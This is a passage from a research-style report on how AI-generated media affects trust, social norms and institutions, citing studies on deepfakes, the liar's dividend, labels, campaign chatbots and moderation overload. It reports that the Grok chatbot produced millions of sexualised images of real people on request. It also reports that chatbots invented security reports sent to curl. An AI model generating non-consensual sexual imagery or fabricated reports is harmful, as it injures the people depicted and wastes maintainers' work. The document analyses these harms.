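This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 clips with g = 0.95.

| Share of fakes (p) | Chance a fake passes (q) | Genuine clips that pass | Fakes that pass | Chance a passing clip is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 931 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 931 | 18 | 98.1% |
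| 0.30 | 0.2 | 665 | 60 | 91.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 665 | 270 | 71.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 475 | 450 | 51.4% |

When 2% of items are fake, a large improvement in the quality of fakes (q) lowers justified trust by only 1.5 percentage points. Even perfect fakes (q = 1) would lower it only to 97.9%. After the same improvement in quality, raising the share of fakes from 2% to 30% lowers trust by another 27 points. When the share is already 30%, the improvement in quality lowers trust by about 20 points.

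When p is 0.02, the number of fakes that pass rises from 4 to 18, even though trust changes only slightly. A test of realism could therefore predict fairly well how many forgeries get through but be of little use in judging how far people should trust recordings in general.

Viewers don't know what share of clips are fake, so they have to guess. Suppose that 90% of fakes and 95% of genuine clips look real, and that a viewer knows this but believes half of all clips are fake. This viewer will give a convincing clip a 51% chance of being genuine. If they act only on clips that seem at least 90% likely to be genuine, they will ignore every convincing clip, even if none are fake. If 2% of 1,000 clips are fake, they will ignore 949 convincing ones, including 931 that are genuine.

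People may well guess too high, since most read little misinformation but, as *Echoes of Doubt* notes, public concern about it is relatively high. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, written before the 2024 US presidential election, cites a poll in which 53% of Americans expected AI misinformation to affect who won. It also cites research in which 89% of the news links that people viewed on Facebook came from credible sources. The remaining 11% doesn't support a guess of one half, though it isn't an estimate of p, since an unreliable site can publish genuine footage.

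The assumption that 95% of genuine clips pass may be too generous. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Without a credit or label, 47.2% said the real photograph was AI-generated and 45.8% said the same of the AI image. That makes g about 0.53 and q about 0.54. Participants had to answer yes or no, and the question may have made them suspicious, so the true g is probably higher.

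With g and q almost equal, a picture's appearance gives the viewer no useful information, and the chance that it is real is 1 − p. At p = 0.02, about 98% of the pictures that these viewers rejected as AI would be genuine. More suspicion would not help them, because they cannot tell which pictures to suspect.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses a single p, but the share of fakes varies by source. If one clip in 1,000 from a news agency is fake, a convincing clip from that agency is 99.9% likely to be real even when q is 0.9. The same clip from an anonymous account that posts as many fakes as genuine recordings is 51% likely to be real. Source credibility can therefore matter far more than anything in the clip. A viewer's opinion of the person shown has a similar effect, because behaviour that seems out of character makes forgery a more likely explanation.

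The formula also holds p fixed while q changes, although better tools can raise both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses a similar formula for political recordings, notes that between 2022 and 2024 the cost of a convincing clip fell from a studio's budget to the price of a consumer laptop. Suppose a new tool raises q from 0.2 to 0.9 and also triples the share of fakes from 2% to 6%. Trust should then fall from 99.6% to 94.3%, more than three times as much as if only q had risen. The damage a more capable tool does to trust therefore depends on how many people use it to make fakes and how widely platforms spread them.

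A genuine clip can also mislead if someone cuts it to reverse its meaning or gives it a false caption. The book concedes that its model assumes voters revise their beliefs in response to evidence, when research on fake news suggests that they mostly don't. The formula is better read as a standard for how much trust is justified than as a prediction of what viewers will think.

### The liar's dividend

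If people believe that any recording might be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that it is a bigger worry than people falling for AI fakes (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* equates the liar's dividend with the chance that a convincing recording is fake. When q is 0.9, that chance is 2% if 2% of recordings are fake, 29% if 30% are, and 49% for a viewer who believes half are. On this account, the liar gains from what viewers believe about fakes, whether or not they are right.

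*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with 15,287 American adults, on whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while the others saw an invented statement that the story was false or the video a deepfake. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true, or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally behind the politician.

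Both versions raised support for the politician when used against written reports, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the appeal to supporters by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose even among people from the opposing party.

The tactic mostly failed against video. The appeal to uncertainty had no detectable effect in either video experiment. The appeal to supporters had no detectable effect in February 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between those dates, which might explain the change. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, and its participants came from a different recruitment website.

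The effect on belief is less certain than the effect on support. When participants in the last experiment were asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words, 44% of those who saw no response thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change. Some participants may have supported the politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

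It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from fear of fakes. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention fake news. The claim of misinformation did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations and better than the plain denial by 0.06, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. Politicians may therefore have been benefiting from much of this dividend long before generative AI, in which case the technology's marginal risk is small. Alternatively, plain denials may work better than they used to because people already have fakes in mind, but the experiment could not test this.

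Grohmann and colleagues found a "liar's dividend" for video, meaning that politicians benefited from dismissing real footage as fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politicians' leadership at about 3 after an apology and at 4.1 to 4.4 after the deepfake claim. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the footage was manipulated.

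Part of that gap probably arises because apologising concedes the accusation, which hurts the politician. The experiment had no condition in which the politician stayed silent, and the earlier video experiments had mostly found no effect when they compared against silence. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain, about a sixth, came from participants believing that the video was fake. Most participants were students, and few people in Germany would have known the politicians, so participants had little to judge by except the video and the statement.

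A similar claim failed in a real case from Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording of a private conversation as AI-generated. Mohamed found that 1.9% of 105 popular comments accepted the explanation and 91.4% expressed distrust. The most common objection was that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Other commenters cited Ardol's reputation. Better voice cloning would weaken the objection about jokes and slang, but not the one about his reputation. Capability can therefore increase the liar's dividend by changing what listeners think is possible.

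None of these experiments found that a false claim of fakery lowered trust in the media compared with silence. Schiff and colleagues found trust 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, but an apology may raise trust by confirming that the reporters were right. One statement from one politician is also a weak test of what years of such claims might do.

### Labels

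A label identifies an item's source, usually as AI, and its effect depends partly on the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

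Putting warning labels on some items in a feed also makes people find the unlabelled items more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Some of that extra trust is deserved, because fakes make up a smaller share of the unlabelled items than of the whole feed. But people also become more likely to trust any fakes that weren't labelled.

Labels on genuine recordings have the opposite effect, making recordings without them less credible. A camera can attach a digital signature that records where a file came from and that a forger cannot copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a case in which 30% of political recordings are synthetic and a detector catches 90% of them. If no genuine recordings have signatures, an unsigned one that passes the detector is 96% likely to be real. If 90% of genuine recordings have signatures, that probability falls to 69%.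 The book presents this drop as a sign that the system works, because it gives honest campaigns a reason to sign. But it also casts doubt on genuine recordings from a witness whose old phone cannot sign them or whose messaging app removes the signature.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, found that AI labels made people rate content as less accurate but had only limited broader effects. In the 2025 experiment on college tuition by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI changed opinions as much as one that claimed to be human. People can apparently find an argument convincing whoever makes it, whereas a recording is evidence only if it is authentic. Labels should therefore matter more for forged evidence than for propaganda that consists of arguments.

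Labels also do little to reassure people who already suspect that images are fake. When Adena and colleagues printed the photographer's credit under the real photograph, the share of readers who thought it was AI-generated fell only from 47.2% to 42.9%. Neither the AI image nor the label noticeably changed how many people signed up for the publisher's newsletter. Readers who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they did not assign those beliefs at random, and people who already disliked the publisher may have been readier to think that it used AI.

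### Warnings and general distrust

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared specific warnings that a particular video is fake with general warnings that fakes exist. Participants watched an invented local official admit to taking a bribe, in either a genuine video of an actor or a deepfake, and rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group heard a version in which noise covered the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29.

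| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence but did not bring the rating down to the control group's. Most participants still relied on the confession, including some who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as part of a made-up story and not as evidence. Spearing and colleagues tested a different scenario with 1,250 people and also found that the warning helped but the accusation still raised ratings of guilt.

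The general warning made people doubt the genuine confession as well as the fake one. The rating fell by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 for the genuine confession, but with about 40 people in each group, this difference could be chance. The warning also did not make participants any more likely to identify the deepfake as fake.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* gives clearer evidence of indiscriminate doubt. The researchers told some participants that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Just 21.6% of them flagged only the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. A warning can improve people's judgement by giving them information they lack, such as which video is fake, but otherwise it mostly raises their estimate of p.

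An accurate correction may not undo all the damage from a fake video, because viewers can know the video is fake and still think less of the person in it. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks reduced belief in deepfakes of politicians but did not repair their reputations. Media literacy warnings had almost no effect. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

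General distrust does not necessarily make people give up on the news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in February and March 2025 with 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. About half tried to tell AI images from real photographs and got only 28% of the answers right. The others took an easier quiz about current affairs.

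The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and slightly lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet people who took it visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more over the next three days. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable but affect careful sources least, so a trusted newspaper becomes more valuable even as trust in it falls.

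Readers learned from the quiz that they could not rely on their own eyes, and some responded by relying more on a source they trusted. The extra concern did not last. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no difference between the groups. About 94% of the quiz takers already subscribed to the newspaper, and they rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. People without an outlet they trust may respond to the same lesson by doubting everything.

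## Social norms: harm without deception, and norms that limit harm

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake. How much harm it does depends largely on the social norms of the people around that person, meaning their shared expectations about what members of their group do and approve of.

What people do and what they approve of can differ. Most pupils at a school might privately dislike fake nude images of a classmate but pass them on anyway, because they see others doing so and hear nobody object. Their dislike is an individual belief, while the norm is what they expect of one another. Norms also differ from laws, since a new law can take effect without changing those expectations.

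Norms can greatly change how far an image spreads. Suppose ten pupils receive a fake nude, and everyone who forwards it sends it to ten pupils who haven't seen it. If 5% of recipients forward it, about 20 pupils will see it in total. If 9% do, about 100 will. Above 10%, the image tends to keep spreading until senders run out of new recipients.

Approval from peers is one reason people share such images. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* reviews research, mostly on real intimate images, in which some American adults who had shared images without consent said they did it "for the upvotes". Perpetrators and bystanders in this research also played down the harm, for example because the abuse happened online.

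*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) suggests that a law may do little to change such habits. It examined two events that happened close together in the United States: the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent, and the closure of MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. The researchers used the volume of other content on three similar sites to estimate how many sexual deepfakes those sites would have carried without the two events. The actual number stayed at or above the estimate on all three. Some of these deepfakes may have come from former users of MrDeepFakes, so the total across all sites could still have fallen.

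### What victims describe

For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 perpetrators in June 2024. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and damage to their family relationships and work. One woman, called Zara in the study, had "really bad anxiety" because somebody might share such an image at any time. A threat can therefore do harm before anyone else has seen an image, and perhaps before one exists.

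Research that Flynn and colleagues review also links this kind of abuse to social withdrawal and to disrupted education and employment. The abuse may also affect women who have not been targeted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that women's greater concern about sexual deepfakes could come from knowing that they are more vulnerable to them.

Nobody knows how common the abuse is. Flynn and colleagues cite surveys in which between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults said they had been victims. In a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been. In another survey, 36.3% of people aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent. The surveys used different methods, so the gaps between their results are weak evidence of differences between groups or countries, but they make any forecast of the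 harm hard to check.

The clearest evidence that norms can cause harm without deception comes from *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026). Participants described a society in which people blame and shun a woman over a sexual deepfake even when they know it is fake. Many thought legal help was out of reach or risky, and preferred silence to reporting. The norms that make the image damaging therefore also make women less likely to report it to the police or a platform.

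People's judgements of the harm also depend on who the victim is. Flynn and colleagues cite research in Australia, the US and the UK in which people thought sexual deepfakes harmed men less than women, and Black women less than Asian or white women. These outsiders' opinions don't measure the injury itself, but they could affect how much help a victim gets.

### Realism as a predictor of severity

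In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos made without consent. Labelling the videos as fictional made the non-sexual ones seem much less wrongful, but not the sexual ones. In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate video without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

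A label tells viewers that a video is fake but doesn't make it look less realistic. The experiment therefore shows that people condemn sexual deepfakes whether or not anyone is deceived, but not that a crude image is as bad as a lifelike one. It also measured public opinion, not the effects on victims.

The interviews give some reason to think realism makes the injury worse. Victims worried that other people would take the images for real, and felt it was up to them to prove otherwise. Flynn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a lifelike fake can disturb a person's sense of who they are. However, the *International AI Safety Report* points out that proving an image fake may not restore someone's standing, because viewers often keep their first emotional reaction to it.

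Realism probably matters most where people would punish a woman for a real image but not for a fake one. It should matter less where they punish her for either, as the Bangladeshi participants described. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate how strongly realism and severity are related, and the participants volunteered to talk about the abuse, so they may have suffered more than most victims.

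Realistic fakes are also easy to make. Flynn and colleagues cite an estimate that anyone with one clear photograph can make a 60-second pornographic deepfake in about 25 minutes for free. Differences in severity may therefore come mostly from who sees the video and how they treat the person in it.

### Grok and easier access

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

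The CCDH estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children together in 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, but this figure is much less precise because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample. Neither total is a count of victims, because one person may appear in many images and some people may have consented.

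Grok made an existing capability easier to access by putting it inside a platform that already had the victims' photographs and a large audience. Anyone could also see other users making the same requests, which may have made the practice seem normal. Musk joined in at first by reposting AI images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

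Many people outside that group of users disapproved strongly. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting, and that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people. Access and public disapproval changed within days of each other, so it is hard to say how much each did to reduce the abuse.

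A misuse evaluation could have given useful warning here by showing that Grok complied when asked to undress a person in a photograph. That matters a great deal when millions of people can make the same request. The evaluation would not have shown how many would make it, or what would happen to the people in the pictures.

### The European Union's ban

In May 2026, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the agreement followed global outrage over Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

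It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the two situations in which a company that provides an AI system breaks the rule:

- The company intends the system to make such material.
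- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

A person or organisation using a system breaks the rule only if their purpose is to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although the limit for small companies is the lower of the two.

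The ban depends on consent, not deception, so labelling an image as fake does not make it lawful. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the law, said in Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people. According to the legal text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. The ban regulates what companies release and how well they safeguard it.

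Realism still matters in the law, because the ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. According to the text, this limit helps keep the interference with free expression narrow. The ban also excludes partly nude images that keep the intimate parts covered and show no sexually explicit activity. Many of the bikini pictures that caused the outrage therefore seem to fall outside it, although other laws may apply.

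Regulators outside the EU also disapprove. In *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, the European Data Protection Board supported a joint statement by 61 data protection authorities around the world about realistic AI images of people who have not consented. It is too soon to know whether the ban will change what users do or consider acceptable.

### Disapproval of campaigns that use chatbots

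Norms can also limit harm. If voters think it is wrong for a campaign to send a chatbot to talk to them, they may refuse to talk to it, and campaigns may avoid using one to protect their reputations.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people judge such campaigns. In February and March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that opposed their view and wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade. Participants then answered questions on 1-to-7 scales. The table shows how far the average answer changed.

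| Measure | AI instead of a person, US | AI instead of a person, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
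| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Three of the 24 differences, all in willingness to take part, are small enough to be due to chance: both AI results and the American result for persuasion. Acceptability fell by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries when the campaign used AI.

Campaigns that combined AI with persuasion got the worst ratings, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected, but the two penalties did not reinforce each other. In the UK, using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the campaign aimed to inform and by about 0.33 when it aimed to persuade. A civic group that uses a chatbot to explain a policy could therefore lose more goodwill by using AI than a campaign that uses one to persuade people.

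Jungherr and Rauchfleisch interpret the AI penalty as a reaction to a broken norm. In support, they report that AI had a larger effect than persuasion on agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". But agreement with it reflects a participant's own opinion, and a norm also depends on what people think others do and approve of. Someone may dislike campaign chatbots and still assume that everyone else has accepted them.

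### Whether disapproval changes behaviour

In the study, people who read about a chatbot expressed a stronger intention to avoid future campaigns than those who read about a person, but they were equally willing to take part in the conversation. Given the 95% confidence intervals, AI is unlikely to have reduced this willingness by more than about 0.2 points in either country.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness had little room to fall, because few people want to talk to an opposing campaign about an issue they care about. This can explain only part of the result, because average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, well above the minimum of 1, and it did fall in the UK when the campaign aimed to persuade.

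Both measures are also based on an imagined encounter, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge they cannot confirm that people would avoid a real one. Disapproval doesn't seem to protect people much once a conversation has begun, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was no less persuasive when it said it was an AI.

A norm could still limit harm if the risk to their reputation leads campaigns to use people instead of AI, but that risk might also lead them to hide their use of AI. A foreign influence operation that poses as a group of local voters has no reputation to protect and discloses nothing. The reputational penalty therefore probably restrains open campaigns more than covert ones. It may also be weaker when the campaign is on the voter's own side, a case the study did not test.

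### Whether the penalty will last

People may come to accept campaign chatbots as they get used to them. If so, a penalty measured in 2026 would overstate the protection that norms will offer in a few years. Some of the study's results support this, since the AI penalty was larger among people who saw AI as riskier and might shrink if familiarity makes AI seem safer.

In the US, the effect of AI on the intention to avoid campaigns rose by 0.20 points for each extra point of perceived risk, which averaged 5.15 out of 7. If the same relation held over time, the effect would disappear when average perceived risk fell to roughly 3.3. The effect on people's view of the organisation rose by only 0.13 points for each point of risk, and would disappear only when average perceived risk was close to its minimum of 1. Differences between people are weak evidence of how the same people will change, but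 these suggest that some disapproval could remain even if people became much less worried about AI.

Comparing the two countries gives another reason to doubt that familiarity removes disapproval. American campaigns last longer and contact voters more often than British ones, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest makes persuasion a more normal part of political life there. Yet Americans penalised persuasion almost as heavily as the British did, and saw it as slightly more of a threat to their freedom. This is weak evidence, because the countries differ in many other ways.

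British participants who tended to avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI, relative to a person, when asked whether they would take part. If they behave the same way in a real campaign, chatbots could reach voters who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

Norms can also become stricter as a practice spreads. Sexual deepfakes had been getting easier to make for years, and were easier to make than ever when the Grok scandal led to a ban. Which norms change may depend on who is harmed, because a woman cannot stop strangers from looking at a fake image of her, whereas a voter can ignore a chatbot.

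### Political content that is openly synthetic

Norms against deception offer little protection from political content that is openly artificial. Kugler and Pace found that people disapprove less of non-sexual deepfakes when they are labelled, which suggests that a campaign could face less criticism for mocking an opponent in an obviously fake video than for trying to pass the video off as real. People who share the video also don't have to vouch for its truth. It may still hurt the opponent's reputation, since deepfakes can do so even after a fact-check.

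Lower disapproval does not show that such videos spread further. Kugler and Pace asked people how wrong the videos were, not whether they would share them, and the chatbot study shows how much stated disapproval and willingness to take part can differ. The Grok images show that openly artificial content can appear in huge numbers, but the estimates count images made, not views, and cover far more than politics. A direct test would compare how often people share the same political video with and without a label, and how each version affects their opinion of the politician.

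## Institutional response: how the same output can cause a crisis or nothing

Norms shape how people treat an output, but much of the damage depends on how organisations respond. Platforms, newsrooms, courts, banks, markets, police and election officials all have procedures for dealing with a false report or a forged recording, and these procedures can stop the damage early or make it much larger. They can also fail because too much material arrives at once, even if none of it would fool anyone.

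In the product model, an institution that stops harm early lowers the share of damage not averted. One that amplifies harm pushes this factor above 1, so it is no longer strictly a share. If a hoax would cost the people who believe it £1,000, but other people lose a further £9,000 by reacting to the believers' panic, the factor is 10. The factor also depends on volume, because institutions can be overloaded. A team that catches nearly all of 100 forgeries a week may miss most of 1,000.

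### Two hoaxes and the stock market

At 1:07 p.m. US Eastern time on 23 April 2013, according to the broadcaster KQED, someone hacked the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency and posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and the S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Associated Press (2013) put the Dow's fall at more than 150 points. Prices recovered almost at once, so the $136.5 billion was a temporary fall in market value, though people who sold at the bottom did lose money to those who bought from them.

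On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on the same platform. An AP fact check in the Dumas Clarion reports that the S&P 500 dropped 0.3%, and The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) says the dip lasted ten minutes. The picture had obvious faults. TweakTown's *AI photo of Pentagon explosion causes panic and stock market dip* points out that the building's columns varied in size and a fence merged into the pavement. Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, notes that the building wasn't the Pentagon.

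Anyone could have typed the 2013 tweet, so a test of output quality would not have predicted its effect. Yet the market fell about three times as far as it did in 2023.

The channel probably explains much of the difference. The tweet came from a news agency's own account, which had nearly 2 million followers and a reputation for reporting such events first. The picture spread through social media accounts and investment websites popular with day traders, and a Russian state news agency repeated the claim in a tweet it later deleted, according to West Hawaii Today (2023). Even in 2013, a careful trader could have checked the news wire that AP sends to other media, where DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports the message never appeared, but three minutes left little time to do so.

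Automated trading may have made the first fall steeper. Some trading programs scan headlines and sell within a fraction of a second, and others sell because prices are falling, whatever the reason. Daily Maverick reported that some traders attributed both the plunge and the rebound to automated trading. This was only their impression, and the US market regulator was still looking into the episode. There is no comparable evidence about which programs reacted to the picture in 2023. Software can act on a short sentence from a news agency more easily than on a photograph, but the 2023 posts also contained text.

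The speed of the denial doesn't explain why the 2013 fall was larger, because the denial came faster that year. AP disowned the tweet at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after it appeared. In 2023, the fire department for the area around the Pentagon posted its denial just before 10:30 a.m., more than 20 minutes after a prominent account shared the claim at 10:06. According to the AP fact check, the picture was already spreading soon after the market opened at 9:30. If the ten-minute dip began at about 10:06, prices had recovered before the fire department posted anything. AP's quick denial may have shortened the 2013 fall, but it came too late to limit how far prices dropped.

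Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations, because the hoaxes differed in so many other ways. An injured president is more alarming news than an explosion near a military headquarters, and traders in 2023 could have learned from the 2013 hoax. It is also uncertain whether the picture moved the market. Snopes says only that it "may have" done so, and a fall of 0.3% is common on an ordinary morning. However, gold and government bonds rose at the same time, as they tend to when investors are frightened. Hoaxes that move no prices rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how often a false report causes a fall. But the 2013 hoax alone shows that a false report can move markets sharply without being realistic.

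### A disputed video in Gabon

In Gabon, a video caused trouble although nobody has shown that it was forged. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view, and the government said little about his health. At the New Year it released a recorded address in which Bongo looked stiff and spoke oddly. Some of his opponents called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and attempted a coup, which failed within hours.

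Technical analysis never established that the video was fake, and a stroke could explain the president's appearance. If the video was genuine, no capability evaluation could have measured the danger, because no AI tool produced the video. In that case, the technology contributed only by making the accusation plausible, in a country that already had reason to distrust official news about the president.

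The government could have reduced the doubt by letting independent journalists or doctors meet Bongo. A second recording would have been open to the same suspicion as the first.

It is unclear how much the suspicion of forgery contributed to the coup. The soldiers said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, but someone who thought the video was real could have had the same doubts. The Bongo family had held power since 1967, which gave its opponents plenty of other grievances. The video was probably one cause among several, and the soldiers might have acted without it.

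### Payment controls at Arup

In early 2024 fraudsters used deepfakes to steal about HK$200 million ($25 million) from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said the employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

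Realism mattered here, as it did with the cloned voice on the phone to a bank, because the call overcame a suspicion that the written message had raised.

But the size of the loss depended on how much money one deceived person could send before anybody checked. The average transfer was about HK$13 million. Even with the same fakes, a check that exposed the fraud after one transfer of that size would have saved Arup about HK$187 million, and a check before the first transfer would have prevented the whole loss. Requiring a second person's approval would help only if that person checked independently, since fraudsters can invite two employees to a fake meeting as easily as one.

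### When volume is the problem

An institution can also fail when its staff believe nothing false. They have to look at an item before they can reject it, so enough poor items will delay the good ones.

The delay grows much faster than the volume. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 12 items a day, and that arrivals and handling times vary at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between an item's arrival and a decision is:

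average time in days = 1 ÷ (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

With six arrivals a day, an item takes four hours. With 11, it takes a whole day, and with 11.9 it takes ten days. Arrivals have not quite doubled, but an item takes 60 times as long. Above 12 a day, the queue grows without limit. The quality of the items affects these times only by changing how long each takes to handle.

arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, shows what happens as volume approaches capacity. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and the second figure generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Authors may use AI, but arXiv says that many of the new papers are thin or fall short of its standards. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich,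 who chairs its editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions a month and three active at a time. It had already restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI text. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

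The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations, have had an even harder time. They rely on outsiders to report security flaws. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received many reports made up by chatbots, including one about a function that did not exist. LWN, a Linux news site, describes what the project tried. The project asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

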